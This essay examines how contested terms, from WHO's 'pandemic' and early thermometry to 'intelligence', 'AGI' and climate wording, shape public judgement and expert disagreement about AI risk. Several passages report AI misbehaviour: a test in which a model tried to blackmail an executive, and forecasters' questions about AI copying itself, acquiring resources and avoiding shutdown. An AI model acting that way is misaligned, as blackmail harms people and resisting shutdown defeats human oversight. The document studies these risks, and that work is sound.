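WHO's planning guidance for flu pandemics had six phases, and the sixth, a full pandemic, required sustained outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. Severity was not a criterion. But until early May 2009, a page on WHO's website described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO removed those words after a journalist pointed out that the new H1N1 virus didn't seem to fit them.

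At the World Health Assembly that May, Britain, Japan and other countries urged WHO to consider severity before declaring phase 6, since the declaration would set off national plans. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, and its director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate. Critics then accused WHO of having weakened its definition of a pandemic to suit drug companies. The most prominent was Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician who took the matter to the Council of Europe.

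The definition mattered because several European governments had signed advance contracts for pandemic vaccine, and a declaration of phase 6 activated some of those contracts. Officials had drawn up these plans with a far deadlier bird flu in mind. France ordered 94 million doses, vaccinated fewer than a tenth of its people and cancelled 50 million doses. Poland bought none, so WHO's declaration did not compel every government to buy vaccine.

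Described without the word, the dispute had little to do with the virus's spread. Everyone accepted that the virus had reached several continents and that most patients recovered. They disagreed about whether a fast but mostly mild outbreak justified plans made for a severe one. That was a question about money and risk, and in June nobody knew how bad the winter would be. Although most cases were mild, a team led by Fatimah Dawood later estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65.

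An independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that commercial interests influenced WHO's decisions. It criticised WHO, however, for having no consistent way to measure severity and for changing the web page without explanation. In "The elusive definition of pandemic influenza", also published in 2011, Peter Doshi argued that the dispute over whether WHO had changed its definition left out a more important problem, which was that officials had planned on the assumption that any pandemic would be a catastrophe.

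WHO's 2013 guidance told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments, not automatically on the global pandemic phase. The word "pandemic" still influenced governments. WHO issued the strongest formal alarm available under international rules about COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March had no legal effect, but many governments imposed their strictest measures in the following fortnight. Cases and deaths were also rising steeply in those weeks, so the timing can't show how much the word contributed.

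### Measuring temperature before defining it

A word can also improve while people are using it. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how this happened with "temperature". To check whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, early investigators needed to know the true temperature at each point, and they couldn't know that without a thermometer they already trusted.

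The people who developed thermometers began with their own sense of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that liquid in a glass tube rose in warm places and sank in cool ones. The tube then proved more reliable than touch. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the tube gives one reading. People could now use the instrument to correct the sensations that had first justified trusting it. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which each stage starts from an imperfect standard and ends with a better one, which can then be used to find faults in the first.

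A thermometer scale needed fixed points, and these varied more than people hoped. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc found that water purged of air could get well above its usual boiling point without boiling. In the 1770s, a Royal Society committee recommended that instrument makers use the temperature of the steam above the water, which was steadier.

De Luc also tried to find out which liquid expanded most evenly. He mixed hot and cold water in known amounts, calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be, and checked which thermometer came closest. Mercury did best. But his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot, and he could not test that without a reliable thermometer.

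In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a check that needed no such assumption. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer is reliable, two instruments of that type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside. This showed that mercury thermometers could not give the true temperature regardless of the glass used, though it did not prove that air thermometers did.

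Thermometers changed the concept of temperature in the eighteenth century, when Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat while its temperature stays the same. Heat and temperature therefore had to be different things. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance, and he spent years working out with James Joule how to connect it to real instruments. Doctors, meanwhile, could use a thermometer to follow a fever without any theory of what it measured. Scientists changed the official definition of the kelvin in 2019, and doctors did not have to revise their fever charts.

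This is the most encouraging precedent for people who want to measure machine intelligence before they can define it, but it also sets a standard that current tests don't meet. Two harnesses gave Astra very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, much as mercury thermometers made with different glass give different readings. Regnault would have wanted to know what in the instrument caused the difference, and OpenAI and ARC Prize have partly answered that.

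We should expect less from AI tests than from thermometers, for two reasons. Developers can train a model on puzzles like those in a test, whereas a company's wish for a higher reading doesn't change how water boils. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, so one number can predict many things, while machine intelligence may be several abilities that happen to have risen together.

### Psychologists test without agreeing

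Psychologists tried something similar with human intelligence, with more mixed results. In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked leading researchers what they thought intelligence was. Lewis Terman, who had adapted Binet's test for American use, said it was the ability to think abstractly, and Edward Thorndike said it was the power of giving good responses from the point of view of truth. Herbert Woodrow called it the capacity to acquire capacity. The researchers did not agree on a definition.

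The US Army gave intelligence tests to about 1.7 million men during the First World War, and schools then started sorting children by their test scores. The journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the testers in *The New Republic* in 1922. He disputed the claim, drawn from the army results, that the average American adult had a mental age of about fourteen. He pointed out that the average adult can't have less than average adult intelligence, so the standard had to be wrong.

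Edwin Boring, a psychologist at Harvard, replied in the same magazine in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting definition, to be used until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, much as an early physicist might have defined temperature as whatever a thermometer showed. People often quote the sentence as a joke or a confession.

Taken literally, Boring's definition makes every test infallible. If two tests rank the same people differently, they must be measuring two intelligences, and nobody can ask which is the better test. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers only because he did not define temperature as whatever they read. Psychologists didn't follow Boring's definition in practice either. They judged a test partly by whether its scores predicted something else, usually success at school. In 1996, an American Psychological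 Association task force under Ulric Neisser reported that test scores correlated with school marks at about 0.5. Variation in scores therefore goes with about a quarter (0.5 squared) of the variation in marks.

Psychologists never agreed on a definition of intelligence. When Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the 1921 symposium with two dozen experts in 1986, they got about two dozen different answers. Testing had continued in the meantime, and the lack of an agreed definition had not made its predictions less accurate.

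The damage came from people drawing unchecked conclusions from test scores. American officials used scores to help justify sterilising people, even though a test that predicts school marks does not necessarily measure a fixed, inborn quantity, let alone a person's worth. Boring had attached a condition to his definition of intelligence, but the scores circulated without it. An agreed definition might have helped a little by making such conclusions easier to spot. It would probably have helped more to require evidence that a score predicted the relevant outcome before anyone used it to make a decision.

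### What might separate the harmless from the harmful

These cases differ most clearly in whether the term automatically triggered a response. "Planet" did not, but "airborne" required a set of hospital precautions and "pandemic" activated contracts. Using the same word to describe a situation and determine the response caused problems in both cases. The burden of the precautions made people slow to accept that COVID-19 was airborne, while "pandemic" correctly described how far swine flu had spread but triggered a response designed for a deadlier disease. Later revisions separated the descriptions from the responses.

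Work on temperature was productive because researchers had checks that didn't depend on the disputed definition. For example, they could see that two thermometers gave different readings, or that ice absorbed heat without getting warmer as it melted. Intelligence testing had such a check in school marks, which it predicted well, but did badly where nothing similar was available.

Five cases can't establish a general pattern, especially when each is famous because something interesting happened. Scientific bodies often revise terms without outsiders noticing, and those revisions might show a different pattern. Haste alone might also account for the harm, since the disputes over "airborne" and "pandemic" took place during emergencies, while physicists had two centuries to get temperature right. A fairer test would take every term that WHO revised over thirty years and have people who did not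 know the outcomes record which terms triggered a rule or payment. If revisions of those terms went worse than the others even outside emergencies, the pattern would deserve some trust.

If the pattern does hold, it is a problem for AI companies' capability thresholds, which deliberately link a description to a response. Extra safeguards cost money and delay a release, so a company has a reason to conclude that its model falls just short of the level that requires them, as a hospital manager in April 2020 had a reason to doubt that the virus floated in the air. Separating the description from the response, as WHO did in 2024, would let evaluators report what a model can do without also deciding what happens next. But the link is what commits the company to respond, and a company that decides case by case could choose to do nothing. Having outsiders judge whether a model has reached the level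 would keep the commitment and reduce the temptation to conclude that it hasn't, provided that the company doesn't pick the outsiders.

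## Experiments on whether wording changes how people judge a risk

Officials had tied precautions and contracts to the words "airborne" and "pandemic", but a word might also change what people believe even when no rule depends on it. The nurse expected "intelligent" to make doctors less careful, and Trump expects "super intelligence" to win admiration. Researchers can test such predictions by giving randomly chosen groups the same information in different words.

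Pollsters have long known that wording can affect answers. In an American example that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser discussed in 1981, 48% of people opposed "allowing" speeches against democracy, but only 21% supported "forbidding" them. The two positions are equivalent, so the choice of verb made a difference of 27 percentage points. Experiments on AI have also found effects of wording, but mostly when people had little other information.

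### Ten names for one system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments with people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In the first, 397 people, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten labels, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence". They learned nothing else about the system, and rated it from 1 to 5 on statements such as whether it was complex or had intentions.

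| Property | Variation in ratings that the label explained | How people rated "artificial intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% | Less familiar than "computer" or "algorithm", more than "robot" |
| Tangibility | 36% | Less tangible than "computer" or "robot", more than "algorithm" |
| Competence | 18% | More competent than "algorithm", "machine learning" or "automated system" |
| Controllability | 14% | Less controllable than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
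| Human-likeness | 14% | More human-like than most of the other labels |
| Complexity | 11% | More complex than "computer" or "automated system" |

The two largest effects are the least surprising. A robot has a shape, unlike an algorithm, so people who rated them differently were just using the words correctly. The effects on competence and controllability are more relevant to risk. People seem to expect "artificial intelligence" to be more capable than an "algorithm" and less controllable than a "computer program".

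But the label made no reliable difference when the same people judged whether the system would be better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, including reading X-rays, predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Average ratings differed by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale across the ten labels, and by about 1.8 points across the tasks. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with humans led people to treat every label as meaning "not a human". Another possible explanation is that people know much more about X-rays and weather forecasts than about the difference between an algorithm and an automated system.

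In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a workplace, taken from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee. In one version, a system assigned a factory worker called Chris to check a machine part. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The story used one of six labels for the system, or had a human manager make the decision.

When the system evaluated Chris, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, depending on the label. People trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". When the system only assigned work, the averages ranged from 4.60 to 5.28. "Sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted label for evaluating Chris and the least trusted for assigning him work, but people still trusted it almost a point more to assign work than to evaluate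 him. The task therefore affected trust more than the label did. The label had no reliable effect on a seven-item measure of whether the procedure was just.

In these experiments, people expected more competence from "artificial intelligence" than from "algorithm" but trusted it less to evaluate an employee. Critics of the word "intelligence" tend to fear instead that it makes people trust machines too much. The result is only weak evidence against the nurse's prediction, because the participants imagined a machine judging a worker, whereas a doctor with a draft is deciding whether to rely on it. Langer and colleagues also measured only what people said, and they acknowledge that behaviour could differ.

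They also conclude that researchers' results can depend on which label they use. Lee had found that people trusted an algorithm about as much as a manager to assign work. A team repeating her study with the label "robot" or "computer program" would have found the same, but a team using any of the other four labels would have found significantly less trust in the machine. The labels' effects may differ less than this suggests, because one difference can just reach statistical significance and another just miss it when the two are almost the same size.

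In a 2020 study in France, *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon collected words that 705 people connected with AI, then compared how anxious 552 people felt about AI when it was described in different terms. People responded more favourably to "computers" than to "robots" or "new technologies". The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to say whether the difference would matter in practice.

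People who hear only "AI" may also think of robots. In the survey reported in *Scary Robots*, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25% thought it meant robots. Changing the label may therefore change what some people think the question is about.

### Human-like descriptions of products

Critics have proposed replacing human terms for AI partly because they think such terms make people trust the technology too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption. Emily Bender, one of these critics, was on the research team, so the team had no obvious reason to want the result it got.

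They invented sixteen products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two drones, and wrote two descriptions of each, both under 80 words. One description used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human characteristics to something that is not human, such as knowing things, deciding things, or having "neurons". The other avoided such language. For every pair, each of the 954 participants saw a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for themselves, and which would give better results for users in general.

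People chose the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust, or 51%. If the language made no difference, they would be expected to choose it about half the time. A result this close to even, from so many choices, makes an average preference of more than two or three percentage points unlikely.

There were some signs that the average hid opposite effects for different products. In the first round, people preferred human-like descriptions of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but plain descriptions of drones. In the second round, Inie and colleagues gave each pair a different type of human-like language, and only the preference for personal assistants appeared again. Across both rounds and both questions, five of 32 tests on individual pairs reached statistical significance, when chance alone would produce one or two. Human-like language may well make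 personal assistants more appealing, but the evidence for the other preferences is weak.

In at least one case, what the product did mattered far more than how it was described. In the first round, 258 people trusted one shopping assistant more and 62 trusted the other more, and the proportions were nearly the same whichever one was described in human-like terms.

People who want plainer names face a problem, judging by the participants' comments: some didn't realise that the plain descriptions were about AI. One person trusted a product that used "automatic pattern matching" with their data "more than any AI", although the phrase was the researchers' substitute for "artificial intelligence". Another chose a legal product because they thought it didn't use neural networks and so was probably more accurate. These misunderstandings made the products seem safer than they would have if they had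 been described as AI.

The experiment has limits. Participants had to choose between two products and may have distrusted both; several wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils. Most participants lived in South Africa or Britain. Participants did not estimate how likely a product was to cause harm.

### The same eight pages in two versions

Eighty words about an invented product may be too few to change anyone's mind. Hou, Hao and colleagues used much longer texts and asked about AI in general in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

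Most participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, either about large language models or about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and purchases. Hou and colleagues edited each set of articles into two versions with the same content, changing verbs mostly used for humans and sentences in which the system was the one acting. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including one about a test in which a model tried to blackmail an executive.

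Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The questions measured thirteen outcomes, covering who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it would replace doctors, teachers and other workers, how well safety testing worked, and whether it was good for society.

Hou and colleagues analysed these with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if the wording had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as probable without an effect as with one. By convention, a factor below 3 in either direction is inconclusive.

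With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2, and was inconclusive on whether AI would match human teachers. Fewer outcomes were clear when each technology was analysed separately, partly because the groups were smaller. The evidence favoured no effect on ten outcomes for recommendation systems and seven for language models, and there was no more than weak evidence of an effect on any outcome.

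The question about losing control comes closest to a judgement of risk. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect was 7.1 for the two technologies together, but only 1.9 for language models alone. Among people who read about language models, agreement that people might lose control fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale after the human-like text and by 0.41 after the plain one. The fall in both groups means little, because the statements after the reading were more extreme than the ones before it. The 0.12-point difference between the groups could be due to chance or to a small effect of wording.

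A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible. Hou and colleagues built theirs around effects of roughly one-eighth of each scale. When they repeated the analysis with half that size, the number of outcomes for language models that clearly favoured no effect fell from seven of thirteen to two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human-like wording has no substantial immediate effect, but much weaker evidence about small effects. The researchers make a similar point, and add that small effects could matter when many people read about AI for years.

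The articles about danger lowered ratings of AI's effect on society by 0.40 points (Bayes factor about 147,000 in favour of a change), while ratings rose slightly in the other four groups. The articles also lowered confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37). The evidence favoured no change on three other outcomes and was inconclusive on the remaining eight.

Concern about losing control was one of the inconclusive outcomes, which is odd for articles about catastrophic risk. The survey statements were more extreme after the reading than before it, which may have hidden an effect. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who had read about danger, but by 0.29 to 0.75 in the other groups. The smaller drop suggests that the articles raised concern about control, though Hou and colleagues did not test the difference. They also report that people who had read about danger later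 described a chatbot in more human-like terms. They call this evidence strong, but the factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their standard.

The people who changed their minds after reading about danger had learned something, such as what the model did in the blackmail test. They may have changed their minds too much or too little, but responding to new evidence isn't a distortion. It would have been much harder to defend a change of opinion caused by using the word "think" instead of "mechanisms".

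Other experiments that vary the content of a message also find effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found in a nationally representative survey that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect on their own. A more alarming message doesn't always have a larger effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while risks to jobs and children had the most. That experiment compared different themes rather than different names for the same theme, and people can think a disaster is likely without feeling moved to act.

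### A bare label and a full description

Langer and colleagues found that a system's name changed people's impressions of it, while Hou and colleagues found that thousands of words of altered text had little effect. These results are compatible because people who know only that something is a "robot" have to judge it by that word, whereas people who have just read eight pages about how a language model works have better evidence, so it matters little whether the text said "thinks" or "processes". Langer and colleagues anticipated this when they suggested that telling people a system had proved accurate in 95% of cases might weaken the effect of its name.

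Other differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. Langer and colleagues changed the noun, whereas Hou and colleagues mostly changed verbs and kept the term "AI" in both versions. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and someone's impression of an unknown system is easier to change than their opinion of AI as a whole, which they may have formed over several years. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that changes the same word in both a short text and a long one.

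If people depend less on a label mainly because they have more information, the label should matter more in much of the public argument about AI, where people often have little. Many of the people who saw Huang's three-word post will have read nothing else about Astra that day. A member of a parliamentary committee with a full briefing is closer to the people who read eight pages, and should depend less on the label.

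### From "global warming" to "climate crisis"

Researchers have studied names for climate change for longer. In 2002 the Republican adviser Frank Luntz told his party to say "climate change" because it sounded less frightening than "global warming". Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011), in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?*, tested the two terms on 2,267 Americans in 2009. Luntz's milder term made Republicans more likely to accept that the problem was real. Among them, 60.2% thought that "climate change" had been happening, but only 44.0% thought so of "global warming". Democrats gave almost the same answers to both, with 86.4% for "climate change" and 86.9% for "global warming". The gap between the parties was 26.2 percentage points with "climate change" and 42.9 with "global warming".

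The study by Schuldt and colleagues is probably the best-known evidence that a name can change public opinion about a danger, but its two questions differed in more than the name. One asked whether the world's temperature had been "going up" over the past hundred years, and the other whether it had been "changing". Someone who thinks temperatures rise and fall naturally can consistently say no to the first and yes to the second. Schuldt and colleagues think a cold winter seems to count against "global warming" but not against "climate change", and that "global warming" also suggests more strongly that people are to blame. They acknowledge that the terms are technically distinct, but doubt that this explains the result, since better-educated people did not respond to the wording differently from others. Even so, some of the 16-point difference among Republicans may come from their answering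 different questions.

The effect has also proved less general than it first seemed. Two later American experiments, in 2015 and 2017, replicated it, but Soutter and Mõttus (2020) found no effect on belief in climate change in the United States, Britain or Australia. A 2021 telephone survey tested both wordings on about 30,000 people in 30 European countries. Belief that the problem existed was slightly higher with "climate change", but the wording made no difference to how worried people were or whether they blamed human activity. People on the left and right mostly responded alike. Opinions may have hardened since 2009, making wording less likely to change them. If so, names could matter more for AI, since many people are still making up their minds about it.

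Campaigners and some newspapers have since adopted stronger terms. *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, by Bruine de Bruin, Kruke, Sinatra and Schwarz, compared "climate change" and "global warming" with "climate crisis", "climate emergency" and "climate justice". Norbert Schwarz had also worked on the 2011 experiment. According to USC Price School, the 5,137 participants were chosen at random from a standing panel of US residents, so they represent the public better than website volunteers do.

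In *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* (The Conversation, 2024), Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reported that people were more concerned about "climate change" and "global warming" than about newer, stronger terms. They found no evidence that the newer terms increased people's sense of urgency, support for climate policies or willingness to act. "Climate justice" generally did worst. People were less likely to express concern when they didn't know a term, so the researchers recommend keeping the familiar ones.

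Goldwert, Van Bavel and Vlasceanu (2024) found that the term used for climate change did not affect people's willingness to act on it (*Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action*). They ran two experiments with 6,132 people, the first in 63 countries and the second a repeat in the United States. The Psychologist quotes them as concluding that working on subtle differences in terminology was not "an effective use of resources".

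These results should worry anyone who hopes to change public opinion about AI with a new name. "Synthetic text extruding machine" is much less familiar than "chatbot", so people who hear it may be less interested. The effect of "super intelligence" is harder to predict, because many people already know the word from films and warnings about extinction. The climate experiments can't show whether it would impress people, as Trump hopes, or frighten them.

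### An experiment on "AGI" and "superintelligence"

There appears to be no published experiment that compares how dangerous people think the same system is when it is called "AGI", called "superintelligence" or described only by its capabilities. This is surprising, given how much people argue about these words.

Some existing work comes close to testing whether wording changes how people judge AI risk. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports when American adults, who were not given definitions, expected various kinds of AI to exist. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, so the public seems to understand "AGI" as something less advanced than human-level AI. But the survey asked when people expected each kind of AI, not how dangerous they thought it would be. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52%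 of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. No second group read the same article with a different term in place of "superintelligence", so the study can't show how much the word contributed. Most of the effect probably came from the article's argument.

A better experiment would vary the name and the facts separately. Participants would read that a company had released a new system, described as "AGI", "a superintelligence", "an AI system" or just "a computer program". Some would read only one sentence containing the name, while others would also read a page of test results. Half of this second group would see results showing that the system could break into a well-defended network on its own, and the other half would see results showing that it needed an expert's help at every step.

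Everyone would then estimate the chance that someone would use the system to shut down a hospital's computers within a year, how many patients this would affect, and how sure they were of their answers. In a similar survey by GovAI, a research group, Americans rated fifteen global risks and on average put the likelihood of harmful consequences of AI at 45% and of cyberattacks at 68%. Asking about a specific harm would be better than asking about "harmful consequences of AI", which one person may take to mean lost jobs and another to mean extinction.

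If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is plausible for questions like these, a study would need about 400 people for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two names. Researchers would also want to know whether the name matters less once people have the test results. Detecting a 5-point change in the name's effect would require about 800 people for each combination of name and text length, or roughly 6,300 in all, which is about as many as Goldwert and colleagues recruited.

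The effect of the name could be compared with the effect of the test results. If learning that the system could work alone raised the estimate by 20 points and "AGI" raised it by 2, the word would do little to distort the judgement of people who had the facts. If the two effects were about equal, the word would be distorting their judgement badly. People might reasonably take "AGI" as a sign of untested abilities, so the researchers could tell some participants that the company's advertising department had chosen the name. Any remaining effect would be much harder to justify.

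This design would still measure only what people say. To test behaviour directly, the hospital could give each doctor fifty drafts, five of them containing a dangerous dose, and a leaflet that called the system either "an intelligent assistant" or "drafting software". If the doctors who read "an intelligent assistant" missed more of the dangerous doses, the nurse would have been right about the word.

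## How much expert disagreement is about words, and what the public makes of it

AI researchers know far more about a system than someone who has heard only that it is "AGI", but they still disagree widely about the danger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' figures for "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. They range from 0% for Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the methods behind current AI, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky.

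Some of this spread must be verbal, because people mean different things by "doom". The word generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and there is no standard method for estimating the probability of doom. In a 2023 post, Christiano gave several estimates, including 20% for most people dying within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. A journalist could report either number as his p(doom).

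### Two camps with one set of definitions

To find out how much disagreement remains when everyone means the same thing, researchers have to fix the definitions before asking. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, did this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which brought together eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and two were specialists. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic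 spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

"Existential catastrophe" meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The median sceptic initially put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 25%. By the end, these estimates were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously.

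So almost all of the gap remained after the groups had agreed on definitions. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well either, since each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Such small changes in belief aren't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when researchers asked scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

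The two groups even agreed that "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100. The project defined this as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to some definitions of AGI. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by then, and the median concerned participant 88%. But the sceptics thought that machines would be slower to master physical work, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. They expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. People who argue about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be disputing a point that both sides of the risk debate could concede.

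The gap did depend heavily on which outcome the question was about:

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 170 |
| Death of more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 5 |
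| The same, within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | about 1.3 |

A reporter could use these answers to say that the camps differ 170-fold or that they nearly agree, so readers learn very little from a p(doom) without a definition and a date. But the ratios exaggerate the change. In percentage points, the gap is wider in the second and third rows than in the first.

The groups' names were also misleading. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

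### What the two camps disagreed about

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for events before 2030 that might change people's minds. The event expected to bring the groups closest together was METR, or a similar organisation, concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

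Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates of catastrophe only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. Most of the narrowing would come from a "no", which would reassure the concerned participant. A "yes" would widen the gap, because the concerned participant would go from 22.9% to 30.5% and the sceptic only from 0.20% to 0.22%. The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of real demonstration that sceptics said they wanted, but breaking into a company's servers does not demonstrate all three abilities together.

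The groups also trusted different evidence. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and argued that many things would have to go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants argued that human survival would require many things to go right, starting from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. People can state all of these differences without the word "intelligence".

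Some confusion over words remained even after terms were defined. One sceptic tied the risk of extinction to machine "sentience", then added that others might just call it "independent agency", which is a different thing. Rosenberg and colleagues also suspect that people pictured different events when they read the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that technically counts as resistance. One concerned participant, listing the sceptics' best points, wrote that the arguments for extinction rely on "vague, ambiguous concepts" like "intelligence".

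The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the project can't show how much of the disagreement among AI researchers in general is verbal. A survey could estimate that by asking a random sample for their p(doom), giving half of them a precise definition of the term and the other half none. If $V_u$ is the variance of the estimates made without the definition and $V_d$ the variance of those made with it, then $1 - V_d/V_u$ roughly measures the share of the spread that came from differing definitions. If the standard deviation were 30 points without the definition and 27 with it, the share would be $1 - (27/30)^2$, or 19%.

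### Tools and agents

Field (2025) surveyed a wider group in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* but made no such comparison. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. All of them saw AGI defined as AI systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

Their views still fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. Others saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The two groups disagree about more than the words "tool" and "agent", because they make conflicting predictions about whether people will always be able to switch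 a system off.

Dividing respondents into clusters also obscures some agreement. Of all respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, but 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, and a person can consistently believe both.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises. Only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

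This evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so that knowledge accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and they could make up a large share of the 25 or so who knew about scalable oversight. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Field had respondents read short texts, some of which argued for taking the risks seriously, and their opinions barely changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics learned the arguments thoroughly and remained sceptical, so teaching researchers the vocabulary would probably not close much of the gap.

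### One intelligence or many

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) offer a more ambitious explanation in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. They argue that researchers reach different conclusions from the same results because they hold different, often unstated ideas of what intelligence is. "Realists" think of it as one universal capacity that people, animals and machines have to different degrees, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. "Pluralists" think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and its surroundings, and that no single scale can rank them.

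Desert ants get home by keeping track of how far they have walked and in which directions, which works well in an empty landscape but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path, in different ways. A pluralist would reply that "planning a path" is a human description, and that ants and people face different problems.

Oldenburg and colleagues think these conceptions lead to different models of risk. Realists worry mainly about a superintelligence that pursues its goals across every domain, look for general alignment methods, and want to regulate systems by their general capability. Pluralists worry about separate harms, such as biased decisions in criminal justice, misinformation and lost jobs, and want rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues call such disagreements "paradigmatic, not merely empirical", and think that settling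 them requires examining philosophical assumptions as well as collecting data.

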